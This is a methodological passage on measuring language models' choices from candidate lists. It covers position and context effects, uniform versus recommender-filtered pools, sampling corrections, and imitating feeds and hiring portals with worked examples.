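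Rajput and colleagues also ran two smaller models that show where the dependence can come from. One of them, Kev-4B, scores each option separately, and its odds barely moved. The other, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is an ordinary language model that saw the whole list in its prompt. A single added option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three. When the options share a prompt, the model can use the text of one while evaluating another, and nothing in its design keeps the odds fixed. (The Qwen model was barely better than a coin toss on these items, so stronger models may be steadier.)

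Models newer than GPT-4 still show context effects. But none of these newer studies repeats the hiring experiment, so it is not known whether a decoy applicant would still sway a current frontier model.

### The order and length of the list

Changing the pool usually moves options to new positions and sometimes changes the number of options. Either change can alter the odds that the model chooses one option over another.

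In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank movies and books for users, then reversed the order of the candidates and asked again. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of items is in the same order in both and 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree. For movies, tau was 0.67 with ten items, 0.55 with twenty and 0.47 with thirty, so reversing the candidates changed the order of about one pair in six on the ten-item lists and more than one in four on the thirty-item lists. When they instead asked for one movie at a time and removed each pick from the list before asking again, tau was 0.69 even with thirty movies.

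In talent matching, each résumé typically has a label as well as a position in the list. Du and Liu (2026) warn in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* that a model may favor certain labels, such as "A," as well as certain positions. They cite earlier research in which language models were more likely to recommend a relevant item if it appeared early in the prompt. Traditional recommenders, by contrast, typically ignore the order of their input.

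Other studies find smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved a weaker applicant to first or last place on a short list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 kept their original choice in 96.5 to 99.5 percent of cases. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products, and being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, although the smallest effect, for Claude Sonnet 4, was not statistically significant. By contrast, Allouah and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1 favored the first column of a shopping page. Researchers therefore can't assume that being listed first is an advantage, and have to measure the effect of position for each model and layout.

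An option's position affects the choice most when the options are similarly attractive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models pairs of investments and then swapped their positions. When one investment was better in every respect, no model chose the same position both times. Models did so in 14 percent of cases when the choice was between higher returns and lower risk, and in 42 percent when the two investments were about equally attractive.

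Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different distraction. In their hiring task, the best applicant met all three criteria. Adding an irrelevant remark to one rival's profile lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85 to 71.5 percent when the rivals met two criteria, but accuracy stayed at 98.5 percent when they met only one.

A logit model can explain these results without a context effect, because a small fixed bonus for the first position decides many choices between equal options and few between unequal ones. The results still mean that position and other irrelevant details are likely to decide more of the picks in a filtered pool, where the recommender has already removed the weak options.

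List length has an effect of its own. Rajput and colleagues kept the right answer and its rival in the first two positions and added up to 253 other options. These are the typical factors by which the odds between the two shifted:

| Options on the list | Unrelated options added | Related options added first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 255 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The unrelated options caused the larger shift, so a long uniform pool can also affect the choice. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found a similar trend on legal exam questions. Jev's choices were unstable on about 21 percent of the questions with four options and about 70 percent of those with 32, but these were different questions, and the ones with 32 options may have been harder. Comparing fifteen random candidates with a hundred filtered ones would mix the effect of the filter with that of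 the pool's length.

### When the recommender's list arrives sorted

Recommenders usually return their results with the highest score first. If researchers show a language model the list in that order, a model that favors early items will seem to agree with the recommender even if it ignores all the information the recommender used to score the items.

Suppose a shopping site displayed eight products with the four best-rated in the top row, and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored ratings. If the products were otherwise equal, the top-row advantage that Allouah and colleagues measured for the model would still lead it to buy one of those four 77 percent of the time. Researchers who left position out of the analysis would wrongly conclude that it strongly prefers high ratings. If a model avoided the first item, they would instead conclude that it disagrees with the recommender's top choice.

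Adding position to the logit doesn't help much if every list is sorted by score, because position and score then move together and it is hard to separate their effects from the picks. Shuffling the list before each choice solves this. Shuffling is especially important when the uniform pools are in random order, because otherwise every feature the recommender rewards will tend to look more important in the filtered pools.

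### Putting the same pair in different pools

The most direct test for a context effect is to put the same two options into different pools and compare the model's odds of choosing one over the other across pools. The pools should be the same length, and the two options should appear in the same positions equally often in each pool.

Suppose researchers place applicants A and B among thirteen random applicants and, separately, among thirteen that a recommender selected. They collect 1,000 choices with each group.

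| Pool | Picks of A | Picks of B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 300 | 150 | 2 to 1 |
| Filtered, first possible result | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| Filtered, second possible result | 90 | 90 | 1 to 1 |

In the first filtered result, A loses more than half of its picks, but only because the other candidates are stronger. In the second, the model no longer prefers A to B, and the change is too large to attribute to chance.

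This test avoids most of the statistical distortions that affect selection gaps and fitted coefficients. Everything about A and B is the same in both pools, including details the researchers never recorded, so a missing feature or a badly fitting curve can't explain a change in the odds. A change in the mix or range of the other candidates can't explain it either, unless the model itself responds to that change.

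Testing whether the other options change a choice requires comparing the same pair of items across pools. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' choices between two items at a time did not fit any single ranking plus independent noise. If a logit model already fails when there are no other options, a difference between pools that contain different pairs is weak evidence about the effect of the rest of the pool.

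The prompt has to be the same too, including any description of the user. Suppose half the choices are for a user whose tastes give A nine times the weight of B, and the other half are for a user with the opposite tastes. Overall, A and B are tied. Now add an option C that the first user never wants and the second wants 90 percent of the time. C takes most of the second user's picks, so the overall odds rise to almost 5 to 1 in favor of A, although the odds between A and B haven't changed for either user. Calculating the odds separately for each user and then averaging their logarithms avoids this problem.

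The test also needs many choices, because only picks of A or B count. With 100 choices per pool instead of 1,000, and the same proportions of picks as in the first filtered result, the odds would have to change by a factor of about three before researchers could be reasonably confident that the change was real. Selecting pairs in which both options have a fair chance of being picked helps. Rajput and colleagues measured shifts only on items where the right answer and its rival each had a probability of at least 5 percent. They also ran the same lists twice to measure how much the odds varied when nothing had changed.

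If the odds between two options shift when the pool changes, the other options matter, but explaining the shift requires testing more pools. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested an open model by keeping a pair of options fixed and adding others one at a time. It did not control how similar the new options were to the pair, so it could not identify the mechanism. Adding a near-duplicate of one option in the pair, then an inferior version of that same option, then something unrelated would help to distinguish the effects of similarity, attraction and a longer list.

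Researchers can avoid this dependence by asking about each option separately. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about every option, adding other options had almost no effect on the answers. But the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the option Jev chose from the list. Ratings collected one at a time may be more consistent, but they can poorly predict what a model will pick from the whole pool.

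## Drawing a uniform pool

Random lists are the simplest kind to make when testing how a model picks from a list. The draw takes a line of code, and most of the decisions that affect the result come before and after it.

### Who is eligible

The first step is to define the universe and decide which of its members could appear in a given choice. In *Choosing to grow a graph*, Overgoor and colleagues leave out everyone the chooser is already connected to and describe each remaining person by the number of connections they had at the moment of the choice. Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, use a similar rule for products, news, movies and restaurants. An item is eligible only if its description existed before the user's request, and the random alternatives exclude anything in the user's history. A looser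 rule gives a larger universe but includes options that nobody could have chosen.

Researchers also have to decide whether the pool should be uniform over posts or over authors. If they draw posts, an author with fifty posts is fifty times as likely to appear as an author with one. Drawing authors first, and then one post by each, gives every author the same chance. The first method suits questions about posts, and the second suits questions about people.

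### How many options

A short list, such as Papachristou and Yuan's fifteen candidates, limits the effects of position and length, and lets the model make more choices on the same budget. A long list, such as the 100 posts Pagan and colleagues used, is more likely to contain rare kinds of options.

In *Scaling choice models of relational social data*, Overgoor and colleagues simulated a similar trade-off, fixing the number of choices times the number of options per choice at 480,000 and varying the split. More choices with fewer options generally gave smaller errors, although the difference was slight when they drew the options uniformly. Their simulation was about how many options to keep in the analysis, but showing a longer list to a language model also uses more tokens. Fifteen or twenty options and many repetitions are a sensible default unless the study is about long lists.

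### Whether to plant a known answer

Researchers can hide one of the chooser's real friendships and put that friend among the random candidates. The choice then has a right answer, so they can measure how often the model picks that friend. But the pool is no longer uniform, because the friend was added deliberately.

That member tends to stand out. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines tests in which a program has to tell hidden real connections from random unconnected pairs. Popular people take part in more of the real connections, so a program that looks only at the number of connections can do almost as well as possible. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) cites a finding that such a program scored the real connection above the random pair 83 percent of the time, averaged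 over 90 networks. Guessing would give 50 percent. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), the figure fell from 97.6 to 55.0 percent when the sites in the false links had about as many links as the sites in the real ones.

A language model that just prefers popular people would therefore seem good at recognizing real friends. Choosing alternatives with about as many connections as the planted friend removes popularity as a clue, but it also removes most of the variation needed to measure preferential attachment.

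Planting the right item in the pool also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) compared lists that were certain to contain the right item with lists from real retrieval systems. On three Amazon datasets, the language model's ranking score was 92 to 95 percent lower with the real lists, mainly because the right item was usually missing. Across eight datasets, retrieval put only 2 to 19 percent of the relevant items among its first 100 candidates.

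Anyone who plants an item in the pool should check that the model sees it. *RouteRec* (Zhou, Kalmykov and Feng, 2026) inserted the right movie into a pool of 50, but the language model's prompt had room for only the first 20, so the movie was visible in 36.4 percent of cases. The paper reports this. If a study left it out, the model would seem to have rejected movies it never saw.

A planted answer is necessary for measuring accuracy, but it is usually better to leave it out when measuring preferences, since neither the selection gap nor the conditional logit requires a right answer.

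### Matching on time or topic

A uniform draw from a year of posts will put breaking news next to stories that are ten months old. Drawing each pool from a single week makes the posts more comparable, as does drawing job applicants from those who applied for the same job. Without such limits, most of the model's choices may depend on freshness or basic suitability, and the features of interest will have little influence.

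Matching candidates on a feature prevents the picks from revealing a preference for that feature, so a study of whether the model favors recent posts can't match on date. Matching on topic needs careful thought in a study of political leaning, because leaning may affect the picks partly through topic. The result includes that part of the effect only if topic is free to vary. Both measurements are legitimate, but they address different questions.

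### Seeds, reuse and order

A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed and code should reproduce the same pools, but a software update can change what a seed produces, so it is safer to save the pools as well. Fixing the seed for the pools does not control the model's own randomness.

Every model and prompt in a comparison should get the same pools, as every system does in the controlled tests of Dong and colleagues. Suppose half the posts in the universe come from group L and each of two models gets its own 100 random pools of ten posts. The share of L posts on offer will typically differ between the models by about two percentage points by chance. Sharing the pools removes this difference, but an odd set of pools then affects every model alike, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second seed.

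The last step is to shuffle each pool, because some software selects rows at random but returns them in the order of the original table. If that table lists the oldest accounts first, so will every pool. Reshuffling before each choice is easy, and it is enough when there are many pools. With only a few, researchers can show each pool of fifteen in fifteen rotated orders, so that every candidate appears once in every position.

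### What random pools are good for

The main advantage of a uniform pool is that its selection procedure is known. Each eligible student in a universe of 700 has a 15 in 700 chance of appearing in a pool of fifteen, regardless of the student's characteristics. Another team can repeat the procedure with another model, or with the same model a year later, and know that any change in the results did not come from an updated recommender. Common features also vary as widely in the pool as they do in the universe, which helps in estimating their coefficients.

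Papachristou and Yuan's phrase "neutral baseline" accurately describes the sampling, but the resulting pool need not be balanced. The random pools in the study by Pagan and colleagues contained more than twice as many right-leaning as left-leaning authors because the collection of posts they were drawn from did. If a platform's past recommendations have driven some users away, a uniform draw from the remaining users will also reflect the absence of those who left.

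A more practical weakness, already seen with mutual friends, is that random pools seldom include candidates with rare features. If 1 percent of the universe are friends of the chooser's friends, 86 percent of random pools of fifteen (0.99^15) contain none of them. A pool would need 69 candidates for a 50 percent chance of including one, and 230 for a 90 percent chance.

Yet Overgoor and colleagues cite earlier research in which 50 to 90 percent of new friendships formed between people who already had a friend in common. On Venmo, 73 percent of public transactions in 2018 were between people who had dealt with each other before, and another 6.8 percent were between friends of friends. A uniform pool drawn from a small, tightly connected network, such as a college's, may include enough friends of friends, but one drawn from a network of millions will almost always consist of strangers.

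Random pools also give a model few close choices. If a model has a stable ranking of 10,000 candidates, the best of fifteen drawn at random will rank about 625th on average, and only about one pool in a hundred will contain at least two of the model's top 100. The picks therefore show what separates acceptable candidates from poor ones, but reveal little about how the model chooses among the best.

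Jdidou (2026), in *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner*, shows how much easier random alternatives can be. Language models had to pick a student's next exercise from a list of twenty, so a blind guess would be right 5 percent of the time. In data from one tutoring system, two small open models ranked the right exercise first in 60 and 65 percent of cases when the other nineteen were random. When the others were plausible next steps, the figures fell to about 10 and 11 percent. A simple program that counted words shared with the previous exercise's name did about as well with random alternatives, at 59 percent, and fell to 6 percent with plausible ones. The random lists mostly tested whether a model could recognize the topic. (Current frontier models are far stronger than the ones in this test and might lose less.)

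### Drawing more of what is rare

*Stratified sampling* divides the universe into groups and draws a set number at random from each. A pool of fifteen might contain five friends of friends and ten strangers. If the model is roughly indifferent between the groups, one choice from such a pool provides about as much information on triadic closure as 24 choices from uniform pools in which 1 percent of candidates are friends of friends.

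*Importance sampling* is the general version, in which each option has its own known chance of inclusion. For instance, researchers might draw candidates in proportion to their number of connections, so that the model chooses between popular people more often.

Neither method necessarily distorts the preference coefficients, but both change the selection gap because they change the mix of options. The unusual mix could also cause a context effect. A reasonable compromise is to use uniform pools for the main figures and stratified pools for the rare features, and report the two separately.

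### When to correct for the sampling

Researchers often confuse two situations here, and the correct analysis of one is wrong for the other.

In the first case, the researchers draw a pool by any of these methods, show the model all of it, and include every option in the analysis. The analysis needs no correction because the model chose from that pool, so the logit formula applies directly under the conditions that make coefficients agree across shown pools.

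In the second case, the chooser had a larger pool, and the analyst keeps the pick and only some of the rejected options. This is normal in research on human networks, where the pool may be millions of people. It could also happen with a language model that had a whole catalog of movies in its prompt. The economist Daniel McFadden worked out the necessary correction in the 1970s while studying how people choose homes. *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* gives the result, which can be derived in a few steps.

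Let C be the pool the model saw and w_j the weight of option j, so that the model picks j with probability w_j divided by the sum of the weights in C. Let D be the shorter list the analyst keeps, and let π(D | j) be the probability that the analyst's rule produces D when the pick is j. The probability that the model picks j and the analyst ends up with D is then

(w_j / sum over every option k in C of w_k) · π(D | j)

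The pick is always in D. To get the probability that it was j, given D, divide this expression by its total over all the options in D. The sum over C is the same in every term and cancels:

P(j | D) = w_j · π(D | j) / (sum over every option k in D of w_k · π(D | k))

This is a conditional logit on the short list, with the logarithm of π(D | j) added to each option's score. It works only if the same D could have been drawn whichever of its options was the pick. A rule that keeps the pick and only candidates less popular than the pick violates this condition, because the pick would always be the most popular person on the short list.

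Daly, Hess and Dekker (2014), in *Practical solutions for sampling alternatives in large-scale models*, give the form that is easiest to use. Suppose the analyst always keeps the pick and keeps each rejected option k with its own probability q_k, independently of the others. For the pick j, π(D | j) is the product of q_k over the other options in D, times the product of 1 − q_k over the options left out. That equals 1/q_j times a factor that is the same for every option in D. The common factor cancels, leaving

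P(j | D) = (w_j / q_j) / (sum over every option k in D of w_k / q_k)

So the analyst corrects for this by subtracting log q_j from each option's score, including the score of the pick. Overgoor and colleagues note that other researchers have been confused about whether to include the pick. If an option that the analyst would rarely keep is on the short list, it is more likely to be there because the model picked it, and subtracting log q_j accounts for that. If every option has the same q, it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, which is why an ordinary logit works when the analyst discards options uniformly at random.

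Omitting the correction can reverse a finding. If a friend of a friend has three times the weight of a stranger, and the analyst keeps every friend of a friend but only a tenth of the rejected strangers, the estimated weight is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the model seems to avoid friends of friends. It is also a mistake to apply the correction to a pool that the model received in full. If friends of friends were ten times as likely as strangers to get into that pool, the correction would raise their estimated weight from 3 to 30.

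Stratified sampling of the rejected options can require much less data than uniform sampling. Overgoor and colleagues simulated 160,000 interactions among 5,000 people and kept 24 options per choice. They compared uniform sampling with stratified sampling, which drew a third of the rejected options from past contacts, a third from friends of friends and a third from everyone else. Stratified sampling reduced the mean squared error of the coefficient on having previously received something from a person to about a tenth of its value under uniform sampling.

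They explain that for a yes/no feature, the ideal is to sample options in proportion to their weight, so an option with three times the weight is three times as likely to be kept. Daly and colleagues reach the same conclusion by calculating the sampling error. Researchers don't know the weights in advance, so they take rough values from a pilot or an earlier study. Daly and colleagues also recommend robust *sandwich* standard errors, which account for the extra uncertainty from discarding options.

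All of this assumes that the logit model is correct. If near-duplicates or decoys affect the language model's choices, a short list without them can give different coefficients from the full pool, and McFadden's correction will not remove the difference. Keeping every option the language model saw is best unless the lists are too long to analyze.

### A warning from recommender evaluation

Researchers have argued for years about using random lists to test recommenders. The standard test hides an item that a user chose and checks how high the recommender ranks it. Ranking the whole catalog is slow, so many studies rank the hidden item against about 100 random ones.

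Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, show that this shortcut can change which system looks best. In their example, three systems each rank a catalog of 10,000 items for five users:

| System | Rank of the hidden item for each user | In the top ten of the full catalog | In the top ten against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
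| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 20% | 57% |

Only system C ever ranks the hidden item high enough for a user to see it, but system A looks far better when the hidden item is ranked against random items. An item in 100th place ranks above 99 percent of the catalog, so only about one of 99 random items will rank above it. Its position in the short list will be nearly the same as if it were second in the full catalog.

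The full paper, *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, found the same reversal with three real algorithms and 6,040 users of the movie site MovieLens. The algorithm that was worst at putting the hidden movie in the top ten scored best when that movie was ranked against only 100 random movies. Repeating the test with new random movies didn't help, because every repetition had the same bias. Krichene and Rendle advise avoiding sampling where possible. Otherwise, they suggest running the test with several seeds and converting the rank on the short list into an estimated rank in the full catalog. For example, second place among 100 becomes roughly 102nd among 10,000.

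Later studies mostly support the warning. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) confirms that sampling can change how systems rank against each other, and finds that drawing popular items more often helps but does not recover the true rank. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) looks for better estimates and concludes that even the best ones may be inaccurate for the top of the list.

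Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, question whether scores from the full catalog should be the standard. People never rate most of the things they would like, so a test on the full catalog counts many good recommendations as mistakes. In a simulation where every user's tastes were known, scores from the full catalog were much too low, and scores from random lists were closer to the true values. This is a good reason not to treat the full ranking as the truth, but comparisons based on random lists are still unreliable, because the remaining error differed from one algorithm to another.

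The same problem affects comparisons with language models. Dong and colleagues tested a language model against *collaborative filtering*, which recommends items that similar users liked. For video games, when the alternatives were drawn uniformly, the best collaborative method put the right item in its top ten 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for the language model. When popular games were more likely to be drawn, the collaborative method fell to 8.4 percent and the language model rose to 17.1 percent. The collaborative methods ranked popular games highly, which worked well as long as few of the alternatives were popular.

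## Building a filtered pool that imitates a feed or a hiring portal

Outside researchers rarely have access to the recommender that selects candidates for a deployed language model, so they usually have to build a substitute. The substitute will never match the original exactly, but readers of the study should be able to tell which system it imitates and which candidates it removed.

### The procedure

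1. Name the system to imitate, with a date. "A social media feed" is too vague to check against anything, while "X's For You feed in May 2026" is specific enough.
2. Find out what the system filters on. Most systems combine fixed rules, such as dropping posts that the user has already seen, with a score.
3. Choose a scorer or train one. It can be a published formula or a model that predicts clicks, applications or hires. All the data behind it should come from before the language model makes its choices.
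4. Apply the fixed rules, then score everything left in the universe.
5. Keep the K options with the highest scores.
6. Shuffle them, because language models often respond to an option's position.
7. Store the features and scores of all the options, including the rejected ones, and the version of the scorer.

The last step, saving the rejected options, is easy to skip. Without them, nobody can work out how the filter changed the mix of candidates or rebuild the pool with a weaker filter.

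*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short formula for the effect of a strict cutoff. If the recommender keeps the top fraction s of the options, each option it keeps becomes 1/s times as common as it was in the full set, and the rest disappear. For example, keeping 15 posts out of 1,500 makes each remaining post 100 times as common.

### What is known about social feeds

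According to *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), social feeds add one step before retrieval and another after ranking. Moderation first removes posts that break the platform's rules. Retrieval then cuts what may be millions of posts to about 500, ranking orders them, and a final step rearranges the list, for example to stop one author from filling it. Brown quotes a simplified scoring formula that adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment and 10 times the probability of a share, then subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait. Under this formula, a 1 percent chance of a share adds as much to the score as a 10 percent chance of a like.

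X has published more about its feed than most platforms have. According to the description released with its code in May (X, 2026), the feed starts with posts from two sources. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches the whole platform for posts that best match a numerical summary of the user's past activity. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by blocked or muted authors.

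Next, a model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking the author. The system then lowers the scores of repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and keeps the K highest-scoring posts.

Two details make this system easier to imitate. The ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so researchers can score each post once for a given user and reuse the result. X also provides a trained miniature version of the model that runs both retrieval and ranking.

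Even so, published code is not enough to reproduce the feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined roughly 615,000 lines of an earlier release, from 2025. They found that the system gathers about 1,700 candidates and drops any post older than 48 hours. But all 30 ranking weights in the code default to zero, so the formula as published gives every post the same score. X sets the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 missing pieces in total, including the ranking models.

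They also found code that the current system no longer runs. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four when ranking for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or inactive, and the checkmark had become one of the ranking model's inputs, with an unknown effect. A researcher who copied the old rule would therefore not be imitating the current feed.

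Ranking weights also change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. An imitation feed that still uses the old weight would include far too many posts that start arguments.

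### Friend suggestions and job portals

Companies disclose less about how their friend-suggestion tools work. VK's first stage relies partly on shared friends, as described earlier. Yu and Saint-Jacques, writing as LinkedIn employees, report in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) that LinkedIn's People You May Know ranks members by how likely the viewer is to connect with them and then interact. LinkedIn keeps the exact formula secret. Papachristou and Yuan used a standard link-prediction algorithm as a recommender, but such an algorithm estimates only how likely two people are to connect, not whether they will then interact.

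Hiring systems recommend jobs to people and people to recruiters. LinkedIn's Recruiter Search returns a ranked list of candidates for a recruiter's keywords, while LinkedIn's InstaJob tool notified members about new jobs. In the version of InstaJob that Yu and Saint-Jacques studied, an application counted as 1 if it got a recruiter's attention and as an undisclosed fraction if it didn't. InstaJob notified everyone whose predicted value was above a threshold, so the number of people selected could vary from job to job, and an imitation that always keeps fifteen candidates would not reproduce that variation.

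The most complete public formula comes from France's public employment service. It compares a job seeker with a vacancy on ten criteria, gives each a match between 0 and 1, and mainly takes a weighted average. Bied and colleagues report these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.332 |
| Skills | 0.332 |
| Distance the person will travel | 0.100 |
| Lowest acceptable wage | 0.066 |
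| Diploma, working hours, driving license, languages, experience | 0.033 each |
| Contract type and length | 0.003 |

Bied and colleagues built a simplified version of the service's recommender from these weights and listed the refinements they left out, which is good practice for any imitation. The formula ranks vacancies for a job seeker. Because it measures how well the two fit, it could also rank applicants for a vacancy, but it would then no longer imitate this service.

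A comparison of a recommender based on search criteria with one trained on past hires found little agreement. On average, the hiring-based recommender's top vacancy ranked 2,027th by the search criteria, and the top vacancy by those criteria ranked 4,403rd in the hiring-based list. A study of filtered job lists could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which of these two reasonable recommenders it used.

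Commercial portals also differ in what they predict. In the published systems that Bied and colleagues review, CareerBuilder predicts applications, LinkedIn predicts applications and saved jobs, and Indeed predicts clicks and applications. The scorer in an imitation should predict the same outcomes as the real system.

### An example with eight applicants

Suppose eight people apply for a job and the hiring portal shows a language model four of them. The portal counts how many of the ten required skills each applicant has, their years of experience, and how many recruiters clicked on their profile in the month before the job opened. Each applicant's score is twice the number of skills, plus the years, plus the clicks.

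| Applicant | Gender | Skills | Years | Clicks | Score | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | man | 7 | 7 | 14 | 35 | yes |
| Boris | man | 8 | 6 | 12 | 34 | yes |
| Grace | woman | 9 | 8 | 6 | 32 | yes |
| Felix | man | 7 | 5 | 11 | 30 | yes |
| Chloe | woman | 8 | 7 | 4 | 27 | no |
| Alma | woman | 9 | 4 | 3 | 25 | no |
| Elena | woman | 6 | 5 | 2 | 19 | no |
| Hugo | man | 4 | 2 | 5 | 15 | no |

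A comparison of the pool before and after filtering belongs in every such study:

| | All eight | Top four |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 50% | 25% |
| Range of skills | 4–9 | 7–9 |
| Range of years | 2–8 | 5–8 |
| Range of clicks | 2–14 | 6–14 |
| Correlation between skills and clicks | 0.05 | −0.84 |

The formula doesn't include gender, and the women have more of the required skills and more experience on average. But recruiters clicked on the men's profiles nearly three times as often. If the portal ignored clicks, the shortlist would be Grace, Chloe, Alma and Boris, and the share of women would be 75 percent instead of 25.

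Suppose the language model chooses only by skills. It picks Alma or Grace from all eight applicants, and Grace from the shortlist. It chooses a woman either way, but the selection gap in favor of women rises from 50 to 75 points because the portal removed three of the four women.

Skills and clicks are almost unrelated among all eight applicants but strongly negatively related on the shortlist, which is Berkson's paradox again. The exact correlation means little with four people, but in a real study a correlation this strong would be a reason to include both features in the analysis.

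### Varying the filter's strength

Comparing one strict filter with a uniform pool gives only two points. Researchers can fill in the space between them by adding random noise to each score before keeping the top K:

noisy score of option i = s_i + T · ε_i

Here s_i is the original score, ε_i is a random number drawn separately for each option in each pool, and T sets the size of the noise. At T = 0 the filter is strict. As T grows, the noise increasingly outweighs the scores and the result approaches a uniform draw.

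A convenient choice for ε is the standard Gumbel distribution, the same one that produces the conditional logit. The chance that option i gets the highest noisy score is then

exp(s_i / T) / (sum over every option k in the universe of exp(s_k / T))

Keeping the top K is equivalent to drawing one option with these probabilities, removing it, and drawing again from the rest until K are drawn. This is called a *Plackett–Luce* sample. The chance that option i ranks above option j is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / T)), so it depends only on the difference between their scores and on T.

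In the hiring example, the noise has these effects:

| T | Chance that Chloe (27) outscores Felix (30) | Chance that Hugo (15) outscores David (35) | Expected share of women on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 5% | almost 0% | 26% |
| 5 | 35% | 2% | 38% |
| 20 | 46% | 27% | 47% |
| no limit | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A little noise mostly swaps applicants near the cutoff. At T = 5, about three of the original four still make the shortlist on average, but the share of women is already halfway back to 50 percent.

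Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, use this method to build feeds for a simulated social network in which every user is a language model. They score each post, add Gumbel noise with T = 5, and show each user the top 20. They add the noise partly so that users don't all see the same feed and crowd onto the same posts.

The effect of T depends on the scale of the scores. In the feed simulation, a post gains one point for a tenfold increase in votes and one point for every 800 seconds it is newer. With T = 5, a post with ten times the votes has only e^(1/5) ≈ 1.22 times the weight, so the filter barely responds to popularity. In the hiring example, the same T gives David 55 times Hugo's weight. Studies should report T relative to the standard deviation of the scores, or report the average share of the strict shortlist that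 the filter keeps.

A sensible design has a strict filter, a uniform pool and two or three levels in between, such as ones that keep about three quarters, half and a quarter of the strict shortlist. Using the same random numbers ε at each level makes the pools change gradually and reduces noise in the comparison. If a preference weakens steadily as the filter gets stricter, the filter is probably responsible. If it changes only at T = 0, the cause may be a few options that appear on every strict list.

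Intermediate levels may also be more realistic. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's ranking code has an option to add random noise, although the code doesn't show whether X uses it.

### A placebo filter

Filtered pools can also differ from uniform ones for reasons unrelated to the recommender. The code might sort the list without shuffling it afterward, or cut long profiles to fit the prompt. A *placebo filter* helps detect such mistakes. It uses the same code and keeps the same number of options, but scores them on something that should not matter, such as a number computed from the applicant's ID.

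The preference coefficients in the placebo pools should match those in the uniform pools, apart from sampling error. If they don't, researchers should look for a fault in the procedure before they interpret the results from the real filter.

The feature used for the placebo filter must be unrelated to any other feature of the options. Surname length, for example, may correlate with ethnicity, and account numbers often increase over time, so keeping the highest ones would select new users. Scrambling the account numbers with a hash function removes that pattern. Comparing the mix of options before and after the placebo filter shows whether any correlation remains.

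One placebo pool is not enough, because small pools vary a lot by chance. A random shortlist of four from the eight applicants would include at most one woman 24 percent of the time. The shortlist in the example is therefore weak evidence that the portal's formula disadvantages women in general. With several hundred jobs, researchers could run the placebo with a different scramble each time and see how much the share of women varies by chance.

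A placebo based on scrambled IDs is a random draw, so it tests the procedure but can't show what happens when the options become more alike. To test that, researchers can filter on a visible but unimportant detail, such as the weekday people applied. If the language model's choices between skilled and less skilled applicants change when everyone applied on a Tuesday, narrowing the list may itself affect those choices.

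### Common failures

Some scorers use the feature being studied. The hiring-based recommender that Bied and colleagues tested takes age, sex and children as inputs, while the one based on search criteria doesn't. If a study used the hiring-based recommender to test whether a language model favors younger workers, it would mix the recommender's treatment of age with the language model's. The usual sign of this problem is a large difference between the group's share of the universe and its share of the pool.

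The recruiter clicks in the example show that deleting the feature from the scorer may not help much. Yu and Saint-Jacques describe another route, in which a scorer trained mostly on one group's data may learn that group's patterns and apply them to everyone, even where they don't fit.

Comparing a pool built with the feature in the scorer to one built without it shows how much difference the feature makes. The pool built with the feature may be closer to the real portal.

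A filtered pool can also fail because its options are nearly all alike. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) explains why common retrieval methods produce such pools. Many systems summarize a user as a single point and fetch the items closest to it. For someone who likes both cooking and football, the point may sit near one interest, or between the two, where few items suit the user. For one type of content, TikTok has added a retrieval source that generates several points per user to cover several interests.

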